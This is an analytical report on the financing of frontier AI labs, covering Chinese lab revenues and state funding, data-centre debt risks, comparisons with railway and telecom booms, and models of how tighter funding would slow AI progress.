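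The revenue figures below come from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a detailed account of Epoch AI's report. Most of the ownership details come from WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traces shareholders through Chinese company filings.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue | Other sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About $4 billion | Its own advertising and online businesses |
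| Alibaba | About $2.4 billion | Its own online shopping and cloud businesses |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | About $1.8 billion | Hong Kong listing; Tencent; government bodies (4.9%) |
| Moonshot AI | About $1 billion | Tencent and Alibaba; government bodies (18.1%) |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion | Its founder's hedge fund; Tencent and others; a national AI fund (0.28%) |
| MiniMax | About $0.8 billion | Hong Kong listing; Alibaba (12.6%); Tencent |

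The total is about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for the two American labs. ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures mostly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out what AI adds to advertising and other businesses.

Chinese models clearly trail the leading American ones, but the gap is much smaller than the difference in revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best openly downloadable model for cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished six or seven times. Anthropic's chief executive,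 Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months, according to Fortune (2026).

#### Who pays for Chinese labs

Large technology companies pay for much of it. Besides funding its own models, Tencent has invested in five independent labs, the four in the table and StepFun. Alibaba has invested in three. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds that AI spending has strained these companies as it has their American counterparts. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan (about –$2.4 billion) in the first half of 2026.

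Shareholders have become much more important this year. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January while losing more than $10 for every dollar of revenue, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Leading independent labs raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from listings and private sales in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to Rhodium Group figures cited in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

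The same analysis puts Moonshot's valuation at about 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek's at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic, so investors in Chinese labs are relying even more on profits far in the future.

State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. If that share applies to the 282 billion yuan of equity investment made by late August, the state put in around 70 billion yuan, or $10.5 billion. Its share is 47% in chips and servers, where banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14%. Rhodium Group expects any further state push to favour chips over labs as well.

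State investment can be hard to see. Moonshot's share register lists no government bodies, but WireScreen traced the listed funds to their own investors and found 18 government bodies, including the national pension fund, Shenzhen's finance bureau and a district office with 0.1%. By contrast, the national fund's stake in DeepSeek would be worth only about $144 million at the 350 billion yuan valuation given by China Daily, but the fund is reportedly the only outside investor with a vote.

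Local governments often invest through venture funds, which they finance with taxes, land sales and contributions from state companies. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* finds that they created an average of 238 such funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but only 115 a year after that, as the economy slowed and rules tightened. Governments also buy AI. Z.ai earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from systems installed on the premises of customers including government agencies, state companies and banks. That share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026 as the company moved towards cloud services, which are cheaper to expand.

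#### Why the comparison is imperfect

A follower needs less money than a leader. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the frontier run of seven months ago was about 2.6 times smaller than today's. Seven months of better methods cut the requirement by another factor of 1.8:

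> 1 ÷ (5^(7/12) × 2^(7/8)) ≈ 1 ÷ (2.6 × 1.8) ≈ 0.21

A lab seven months behind needs only about a fifth of the leader's compute. Li (2026) says in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train. The lag alone could explain a fivefold saving, and lower prices, more efficient engineering and learning from rivals could explain the remaining factor of two.

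Some of that learning comes from published research, and some from distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If American labs ran out of money, Chinese labs would lose some of the work they learn from and would have to spend more to keep up the same pace.

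Limited access to chips also distorts the comparison. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 partly because it couldn't get enough AI chips, so more money wouldn't have helped it much. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI infrastructure spending to double to $139 billion in 2026, as domestic supply improves and Nvidia chips become easier to buy. That is still less than a fifth of the US level. Rhodium thinks finance is also a constraint, because weak household spending is reducing the profits that pay for AI.

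Chinese labs' models can be widely used even when the labs earn little revenue. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, few of whom seem likely to pay. Several Chinese labs also let anyone download and run their models. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash this way in August 2026, and within three weeks 26 other companies were selling access to it. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

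China is therefore good evidence that labs can stay within months of the frontier on little revenue, with investors and parent companies paying most of the costs. But it provides little evidence that a state would pay to advance the frontier if adoption stalled, because Chinese labs have many users, fast-growing sales and more advanced labs to follow. For example, Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

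### Would it take another Manhattan Project?

The United States paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, two enormous technical projects that had no customers. The table compares spending in each project's peak year with one lab's compute bill, using $32 trillion for US GDP and $5 trillion for the Gulf funds' assets.

| One year's spending | Share of US GDP | Share of Gulf funds' assets |
|---|---|---|
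| Anthropic's compute now: $40 billion | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| After two years of doubling: $160 billion | 0.5% | 3% |
| After two years of quadrupling: $640 billion | 2% | 13% |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 0.4% | |
| Apollo programme, 1966 | 0.4% | |

A government spending 0.4% of GDP would have about $128 billion a year. That would cover the bill for about 20 months if the bill doubled every year, or about ten months if it quadrupled. If the government paid only for research, assumed to be half the total, those periods would extend to 32 and 16 months. The entire Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or 0.9% of one year's GDP. The same share today would be nearly $290 billion, enough for three years of one lab's compute if the yearly bills were $40 billion, $80 billion and $160 billion.

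Public funding could therefore cover one or two labs for a few years, but governments would find it harder to keep up with the growth in costs. NASA's spending rose eightfold between 1961 and 1966, or about 50% a year, one of the fastest peacetime expansions of any US agency. That matches the growth implied by Anthropic's contracts through 2030 but is well short of doubling every year. NASA's spending then fell for several years, starting before the first Moon landing.

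The Gulf funds could pay for a lab for longer than their yearly plans would cover, but only by selling other assets. In the doubling case, three years of bills for a single company would use almost 6% of their total assets.

The Manhattan Project took place during a world war, when US military spending was close to 40% of GDP. The bomb took only about 1% of the military budget, or 0.4% of GDP, and officials could hide it from most of Congress. Defence now takes about 3% of GDP, so spending 0.4% of GDP on AI would use roughly an eighth of the defence budget, and Congress would have to debate it openly.

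Apollo is the closer parallel, since Congress voted for it in peacetime. It had a rival that was visibly ahead, a goal that anyone could check and a deadline. It went ahead even though most polls in the 1960s found that a majority of Americans thought it wasn't worth the cost. The rising opposition to data centres that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, up 12 points in four months in a US survey, might not be decisive either.

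Rivalry with China is a similar motive now, but other conditions are less favourable. The federal deficit was about 0.5% of GDP in 1966 and is now around 6%. Frontier AI has no agreed endpoint, and public money would go to companies with very rich shareholders. The government can also control frontier models without paying for them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide.

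Above all, Congress would have little reason to spend $100 billion a year on AI training while private investors are still funding it through the stock market. Its willingness to pay would be tested only if that funding stopped. The CHIPS Act, a $52 billion programme to support the chip industry, took more than two years to pass, and OpenAI couldn't survive that long without investors at its current losses.

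Congress can act much faster in a financial panic. In 2008, it approved $700 billion for troubled banks about two weeks after the Treasury asked. If falling AI investment threatened the banks and insurers that have lent to the industry, a similar rescue would be quite likely. But it could protect those lenders without paying for another training run.

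## What could make the money stop, and what happened in earlier booms?

A financial panic could stop AI funding. Funding could also tighten slowly if each generation of data centres took longer to build than the last and investors waited to see what each one earned before paying for the next.

### Does every tenfold increase in compute add a year?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that there would be a gradual slowdown. OpenAI then had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and nobody knows what a thousand times as much would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for it all at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expected investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, look at the returns and then decide whether to continue.

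How long they have to wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to releasing the resulting model. Larger projects run into slower constraints:

| What the lab has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
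| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. If a lab multiplies its compute by 2.2 at each step, as OpenAI was then doing every year, and must finish each step before starting the next, each step takes about four months longer than the last. The first takes 1.3 years instead of one, and the fifth takes 2.7. Together, the five steps multiply compute about 50-fold and take ten years instead of five. Epoch AI similarly projects that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

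The estimate is rough. The same essay puts the increase in lead time at eight months for each tenfold increase, but says four is plausible. At four months, the five steps would take less than two years longer than the trend. Builders can also beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

So far, the predicted slowdown hasn't happened. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about three times its 2025 level, and Anthropic's bill has been growing fourfold a year. Investors paid for the next generation of data centres without waiting for the previous one. By June 2026, Anthropic had signed hundreds of billions of dollars of leases on capacity that wasn't ready. Quarterly sales of existing models also gave investors evidence about returns long before the new data centres opened.

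Physical delays are still occurring, though. Oracle recently told the developer of a New Mexico data centre that late power supplies should excuse it from some of its obligations, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 also implies somewhat slower growth in capacity. Epoch AI may have been right about construction but wrong about investors' patience. If so, investors have made a gradual slowdown less likely but increased the risk of a sudden one, because several generations of data centres will already be under construction if the first one disappoints.

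### Lenders have already become choosier

Borrowing for data centres was getting harder by October 2026. All four high-yield data-centre bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data centre for Meta, received 98.5 cents for each dollar it promised to repay, even though it offered 7.875% interest. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi had also reportedly become more cautious about lending to such projects.

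No developer had yet withdrawn a major deal. Higher financing costs eliminate the weakest projects first, since a data centre expected to return 12% a year isn't worth building if the money costs nearly 12%. Construction would slow gradually as fewer projects offered enough return to justify the financing.

### How would a sudden stop spread?

A sudden stop in funding would probably start with a fall in share prices. Some investors buy shares with borrowed money and have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. In July, the Bank of England said that borrowing in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). If share prices fell, labs would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, or postpone their share sales.

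Debt would become more expensive next, because lenders count on shareholders to keep a borrower going through a bad year. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion at 7% interest and receives $1.2 billion a year in rent. The rent covers the $700 million in annual interest. If the developer has to refinance at 15%, the interest rises to $1.5 billion, which is more than the rent.

The structure of some of the largest deals creates that danger. In *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！*, 董 describes short-term bank loans that finance assets leased for 15 to 19 years. The borrowers will have to refinance between 2028 and 2032, at whatever interest rates apply then.

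A single failed tenant could hurt many lenders. Morgan Stanley counted 20 high-yield data-centre bonds, and seven of them rely on rent from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Those seven are worth $14.1 billion, or 31% of the total, according to 董's *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*. In late September, they paid about 4 percentage points more than safe government debt. Bonds for similar buildings with Google's backing paid only about 2 points more than that debt, so investors were already demanding a higher return for relying on CoreWeave.

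If tenants default, lenders turn to the guarantors. According to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), the Federal Reserve notes that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral. The chip makers would have to pay out when their own sales were falling and the chips were hard to sell. Lenders would then trust the chip makers' other guarantees less, including those behind healthy labs' data centres.

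Labs that couldn't raise money would order less compute. The cloud companies would lose expected revenue, their shares would fall, and the process would begin again.

### November 2026 as a partial test

Parts of this chain happened in the autumn of 2026. CoreWeave's bond yields passed 15% in mid-October, and its shares fell about 15.5% in a day (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). Some companies postponed stock-market listings.

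On 5 November, after the Democrats' sweeping victory in the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that politicians would restrict data-centre construction. AMD fell 17% and Nvidia 9%, while Amazon and Alphabet each fell only 2.2%. The annual price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of almost 12.7% of the amount insured.

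Two weeks later, the Nasdaq 100 had its worst week since March 2020 because of worries about the returns on AI investment, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). Companies in the broader Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value that week, though prices then partly recovered.

The trouble did not reach the step that matters most for labs, which is raising money. Anthropic completed its record listing that same month. By the end of November, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt had fallen to about 9.6% of the amount insured per year. But no large tenant defaulted, so the episode did not test whether the guarantors could pay.

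### What central banks are worried about

In its latest warning, published on 26 November, the Bank of England expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, and AI businesses to need still more financing in 2027. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) quotes the Bank as saying that deepening links make it "more likely for stress in one area to propagate to another". The Bank also said the hyperscalers' commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

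The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified November's falls by cutting their borrowing, with little effect on other markets. It warned that in a more severe shock, large investors might also have to sell government bonds. The Bank also thinks the scale of borrowing for AI could be pushing up real interest rates worldwide, which would raise the cost of financing the boom.

The Bank thought share prices still looked high after the November falls. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports the Bank's view that valuations depend heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expect. In July, the Bank had questioned the "scale and timing of future productivity gains", as quoted in Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. The normal-technology view predicts late gains, so the Bank's concern is close to the starvation argument.

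The Federal Reserve's report of 13 November found that hedge funds' borrowing was the highest relative to their assets since its data began in 2013. In its survey of risks over the next 12 to 18 months, 87% of respondents named AI, up from 50% in May, according to 澎湃新闻's *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (2026). Some of them meant AI-driven cyberattacks, so the increase doesn't only reflect financial concerns. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warned that AI companies' valuations require very ambitious earnings and that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

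These warnings describe how much damage a disappointment could do, but none gives the probability of one. In December 2025, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said AI companies differed from those of the dotcom era because they had "positive cash flows", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The largest technology companies have since spent their spare cash, which makes the warnings harder to dismiss.

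### What could trigger it?

Bailey listed three possible causes in November 2026: markets might have overvalued the returns, profits might arrive late, or public trust might weaken. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises his remarks.

Funding could stop for reasons other than slow adoption, so a lab could lose it even while its customers were spending more than ever. In mid-October, unexpectedly high inflation briefly pushed the US government's ten-year borrowing cost above 5.3%, which may have contributed to the fall in CoreWeave's shares and bonds. The 5 November fall followed an election. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

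Slow adoption is more dangerous when combined with another shock. Investors expecting large profits in 2029 might tolerate weak sales while safe bonds pay 3%, but stop investing if those bonds pay 5.5%. Weak sales would also leave a lab with less cash to survive a panic that began elsewhere.

### How fast could spending fall?

Signed contracts would sustain much of the spending for a year or more. Anthropic has enough cash to pay the $70.7 billion it owes for the year to September 2027. That amount is well above its current compute bill, so its spending would rise considerably even if it signed no new contracts.

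The cloud companies can cut spending more easily in later years. Suppose contracts cover 80% of a company's planned spending next year, 50% the year after and 20% in the third year. If it stopped signing new ones, it could cut planned spending by 20% in the first year, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. The real proportions vary, but the pattern should be similar because companies commit to the near future first.

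Contracts are hard to get out of even when a project runs late. In the New Mexico case, people familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would still owe its lease payments if the site never received power. Microsoft has chosen to tighten its oversight of some suppliers' projects. This might let it catch delays early, but it doesn't cancel the leases.

These commitments sustain spending only while the buyer can pay. A lab that ran out of cash would try to renegotiate, and its landlord might accept half the rent rather than leave the building empty. A financially weak lab could go bankrupt in the second year because of the obligations that kept its compute growing in the first.

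### Railways and telecoms

Two earlier booms show how long investment can outpace customer demand, and what it leaves behind. The figures are approximate, especially those for the 1840s.

| | British railways | US telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly investment | About 7% of GDP in 1847 | A little over 1% of GDP in 2000 |
| Years in which money ran ahead of revenue | About five, from 1844 | Four to five, from 1996 |
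| Peak in share prices | August 1845 | March 2000 |
| Fall in investment | About three-quarters by 1850 | More than half by 2003 |
| Use afterwards | From about 70 million passenger journeys in 1850 to 160 million in 1860 | From 3% of US adults with home broadband in 2000 to 55% in 2008 |

AI falls between the two. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $735 billion in 2026, equal to 2.3% of US GDP, although some of that money goes abroad and some isn't for AI. The Federal Reserve says only that the pace of investment may soon exceed the 1990s telecom cycle's, so it is probably comparing different categories of spending.

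#### Britain's Railway Mania

Britain's first main railway lines were very profitable. The London and Birmingham Railway paid dividends of 10% in the mid-1840s, and investors hoped that hundreds of proposed lines would do as well. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and August 1845.

Buyers of new railway shares paid only a small part of the price at first. On a £50 share, an investor might pay £5 and owe the other £45, which the company could call for as it built the line. Investors still owed this money when share prices fell, so construction spending kept rising for two years after the market peaked. By 1847, railway companies were spending roughly £5 on construction for every £1 of revenue.

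Many shareholders had to sell other investments or borrow to meet these calls, which added to the strain in Britain's financial crisis of 1847. By 1850, railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Companies abandoned about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorised.

Historians disagree about whether investors should have seen this coming. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology bubbles, argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors had reliable figures showing there wouldn't be enough demand. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), the economic historian Gareth Campbell finds that share prices made sense for people who could foresee dividends over the next few years but not the decline after that. On Campbell's account, a few good years can mislead even careful investors, and Anthropic's recent sales could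 do the same.

People kept using railways after the crash, and the technology kept improving. Engineers laid the first steel rails at Derby in 1857. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power contributed most to British productivity growth after 1850, when high-pressure engines spread. Adoption took decades, which is consistent with the normal-technology view, but investors had paid for much of the railway network within a few years.

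#### The US telecom boom

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone markets to competition, and new companies borrowed heavily to build networks. Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, showed in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was only about doubling each year. Over four years, the popular figure implied about 25,000-fold growth, compared with 16-fold at the measured rate.

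Better equipment added to the excess capacity. Engineers could send many colours of light through one fibre, so each fibre could carry far more data without another trench being dug. According to estimates from around 2002, less than 5% of long-distance fibre was in use.

Telecom investment fell much sooner after the market peak than railway investment had. New companies needed to keep selling bonds, and buyers lost interest in late 2000. Phone companies could also quickly stop ordering equipment, and suppliers such as Lucent lost heavily. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

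Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash, and cheap fibre later helped companies such as YouTube. Progress in optical transmission was less steady. Laboratories first sent 1 terabit per second through a single fibre in 1996, and NEC reached about 11 in 2001. NTT's record in 2006 was only 14, but NEC passed 100 in 2011. Equipment makers had cut their research budgets after the crash, and carriers with unused fibre had little reason to pay for faster systems. However, the next big improvement also needed faster electronics, so the lack of money may explain only part of the slowdown.

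AI research depends on costly equipment, so it is more like the optical laboratories of the telecom boom than Victorian locomotive works. The telecom crash is therefore a more worrying precedent for capability growth than the railway crash, even though use recovered after both.

### How quickly do chips lose value?

Tunnels and embankments from the 1840s still carry trains, and fibre can remain useful for decades. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, even if they still work, because newer ones do more for the same price.

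If a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a three-year-old chip is worth about 46% of its original price (1 ÷ 1.3³), before allowing for its higher electricity use. The table applies this rate to the $34.5 billion financing of Anthropic's Google chips, assuming the loan equals the chips' purchase price and has the same five-year repayment schedule as before.

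| Years after purchase | Value of the chips | Debt remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26.5 billion | $28.4 billion |
| 2 | $20.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
| 3 | $15.7 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 4 | $12.1 billion | $7.7 billion |

Even in a normal market, the chips would be worth slightly less than the debt in the first two years. Shortages have recently kept the value of old chips above this level, but a glut could push it below. Operating a finished data centre costs only about 7% of the rent OpenAI paid per gigawatt in 2025, so owners competing for tenants could cut rents by more than 90% and still recover some of their original costs. Lenders would then lose heavily, and any lab with cash could rent compute very cheaply.

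That bargain wouldn't last as long as cheap fibre did. Owners would have to replace the servers, which make up most of a data centre's cost, within several years to keep up. The buildings and power connections would last much longer.

### Other ways the comparison fails

The companies paying for AI are richer than most telecom newcomers were. The Federal Reserve notes that the hyperscalers' strong cash flows reduced their need for debt, at least until this year.

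But profitable companies also took part in the Railway Mania, and it damaged them. The London and North Western Railway, which absorbed the London and Birmingham in 1846, had roughly halved its dividend by 1850. Established railways had built costly branches and new lines partly to keep out rivals, much as Alphabet is now defending its search business.

The shortage of compute makes demand for AI look much healthier than demand for fibre did. But some of that demand comes from labs' own research and from start-ups spending investors' money, and both would shrink if funding fell.

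AI investors are also betting on what future models might do, which current customer numbers don't measure. A railway's value depended on traffic, so weak traffic was strong evidence against it. Someone who buys shares in a lab because it might automate most office work by 2035 can remain optimistic despite poor sales in 2027. This could keep money flowing through a longer period of slow adoption than railway or telecom investors would have tolerated. But two disappointing generations of models could drive those investors away even if existing customers kept paying, a risk that railways didn't face.

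## How much would AI progress slow if funding tightened?

If labs couldn't raise more money, they would have to stop adding compute. The effect on AI progress would depend on how much better methods and AI's own research work could make up for the missing chips. Depending on the model of AI progress used, halving the growth rate of compute could double the time needed to reach a given capability or lengthen it by only a quarter.

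### A model in which progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the 50% time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially over roughly that period.

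The model has four quantities:

- Y, the time horizon
- C, the compute used to train a model
- E, the compute used for experiments
- A, the efficiency of the lab's methods (if A doubles, each chip does the work of two)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year is ln 4, or 1.39. The derivation has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C. A 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about γ%, so growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
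2. Experiments improve the methods, but good ideas get harder to find as methods improve. The growth of A is therefore proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, where λ and β are positive constants.
3. If methods improve faster than experiments can support, A^β grows faster than E^λ and the improvement slows. The growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E.
4. If training and experiments each take a steady share of research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total.

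Putting these together gives:

> growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The third step makes this result severe. In this model, when compute growth slows, improvement in methods slows in the same proportion, because researchers learn what works by running experiments. The adjustment takes months.

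### From fourfold growth to twofold

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The horizon therefore grows 0.885 times as fast as compute (0.454 × 1.95), and its doubling time is:

> compute growing fourfold a year: ln 2 ÷ (0.885 × ln 4) = 0.56 years, or 6.8 months
>
> compute growing twofold a year: ln 2 ÷ (0.885 × ln 2) = 1.13 years, or 13.6 months

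The first result is close to the seven months METR measured. The second is twice as long, because ln 4 is twice ln 2.

A funding squeeze limits spending, but each dollar still buys more computing power over time. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 30% more per year. The last column shows how long a lab's models would take to progress from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take a working month of 21 days.

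| Growth in research spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Horizon doubles every | From one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.9-fold | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| Twofold | 2.6-fold | 10 months | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 1.95-fold | 14 months | 5.1 years |
| None | 1.3-fold | 36 months | 13 years |

The first row is close to OpenAI's recent growth. The third row matches the growth implied by Anthropic's contracts through 2030, so progress could slow by half even if Anthropic paid for everything it has ordered and investors did not panic.

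### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models in a family share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

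The results fit this prediction fairly well. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. Correcting for how efficiently developers had balanced each model's size against its amount of training data raised this to 95%.

It is still a small test. The Qwen horizons are inferences from benchmark scores, and the team measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The largest models also did somewhat worse than a straight line predicts. If that shortfall is real, each further increase in compute yields less improvement, and a slowdown would cause longer delays than the main model shows.

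### Where the seven-year delay comes from

The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate.

AI then reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, it reaches them seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth must happen after the slowdown begins. If we allow for the bend in the Llama and Qwen results, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

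Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and its dates already look too late. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, describes a more recent doubling time of 3.5 months. At that pace, a lab would go from one-day to one-month tasks in about 15 months, perhaps before tighter funding had much effect on its compute.

The faster pace also conflicts with the model's assumption of steady growth. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on three of four measures around the time labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Changes in method seem to have increased how much progress labs get from a given growth in compute. If the doubling time is now 3.5 months and the model's proportional rule still holds, halving the growth of compute would return the doubling time to seven months, as in 2019–2025.

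### What METR found at Anthropic

The model also assumes that research labour doesn't limit progress. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more chips.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data, held about fifteen interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

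METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

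Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

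Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### Can AI researchers replace chips?

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, calculates roughly how much:

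| What has to speed up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | 2 times |
| Improvements in methods, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2–3 times |
| Research labour, if labour and experimental compute matter equally | 4–9 times |
| Research labour now, after months in which researchers have used up the easier ideas | About 10 times |

The third row is the square of the second because, if progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute, and compute doesn't change, tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra's final figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

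These estimates suggest that labour can replace some of the missing compute. Under the same formula, a lab that lost half its experimental compute would need twice the research labour to keep improving its methods at the same rate, and it would still have less compute for training.

When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI raised effective labour tenfold every year while compute grew fourfold, the same formula gives a cut of only about 28%. Even after that cut, progress would be slightly faster than it was with human researchers and the original growth in compute.

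Tenfold growth every year is a demanding assumption, though. Automated AI researchers also run on chips, so a lab short of compute has to choose between running more of them and running the experiments they propose.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to test their extra ideas. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The paper's model gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so a lab can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

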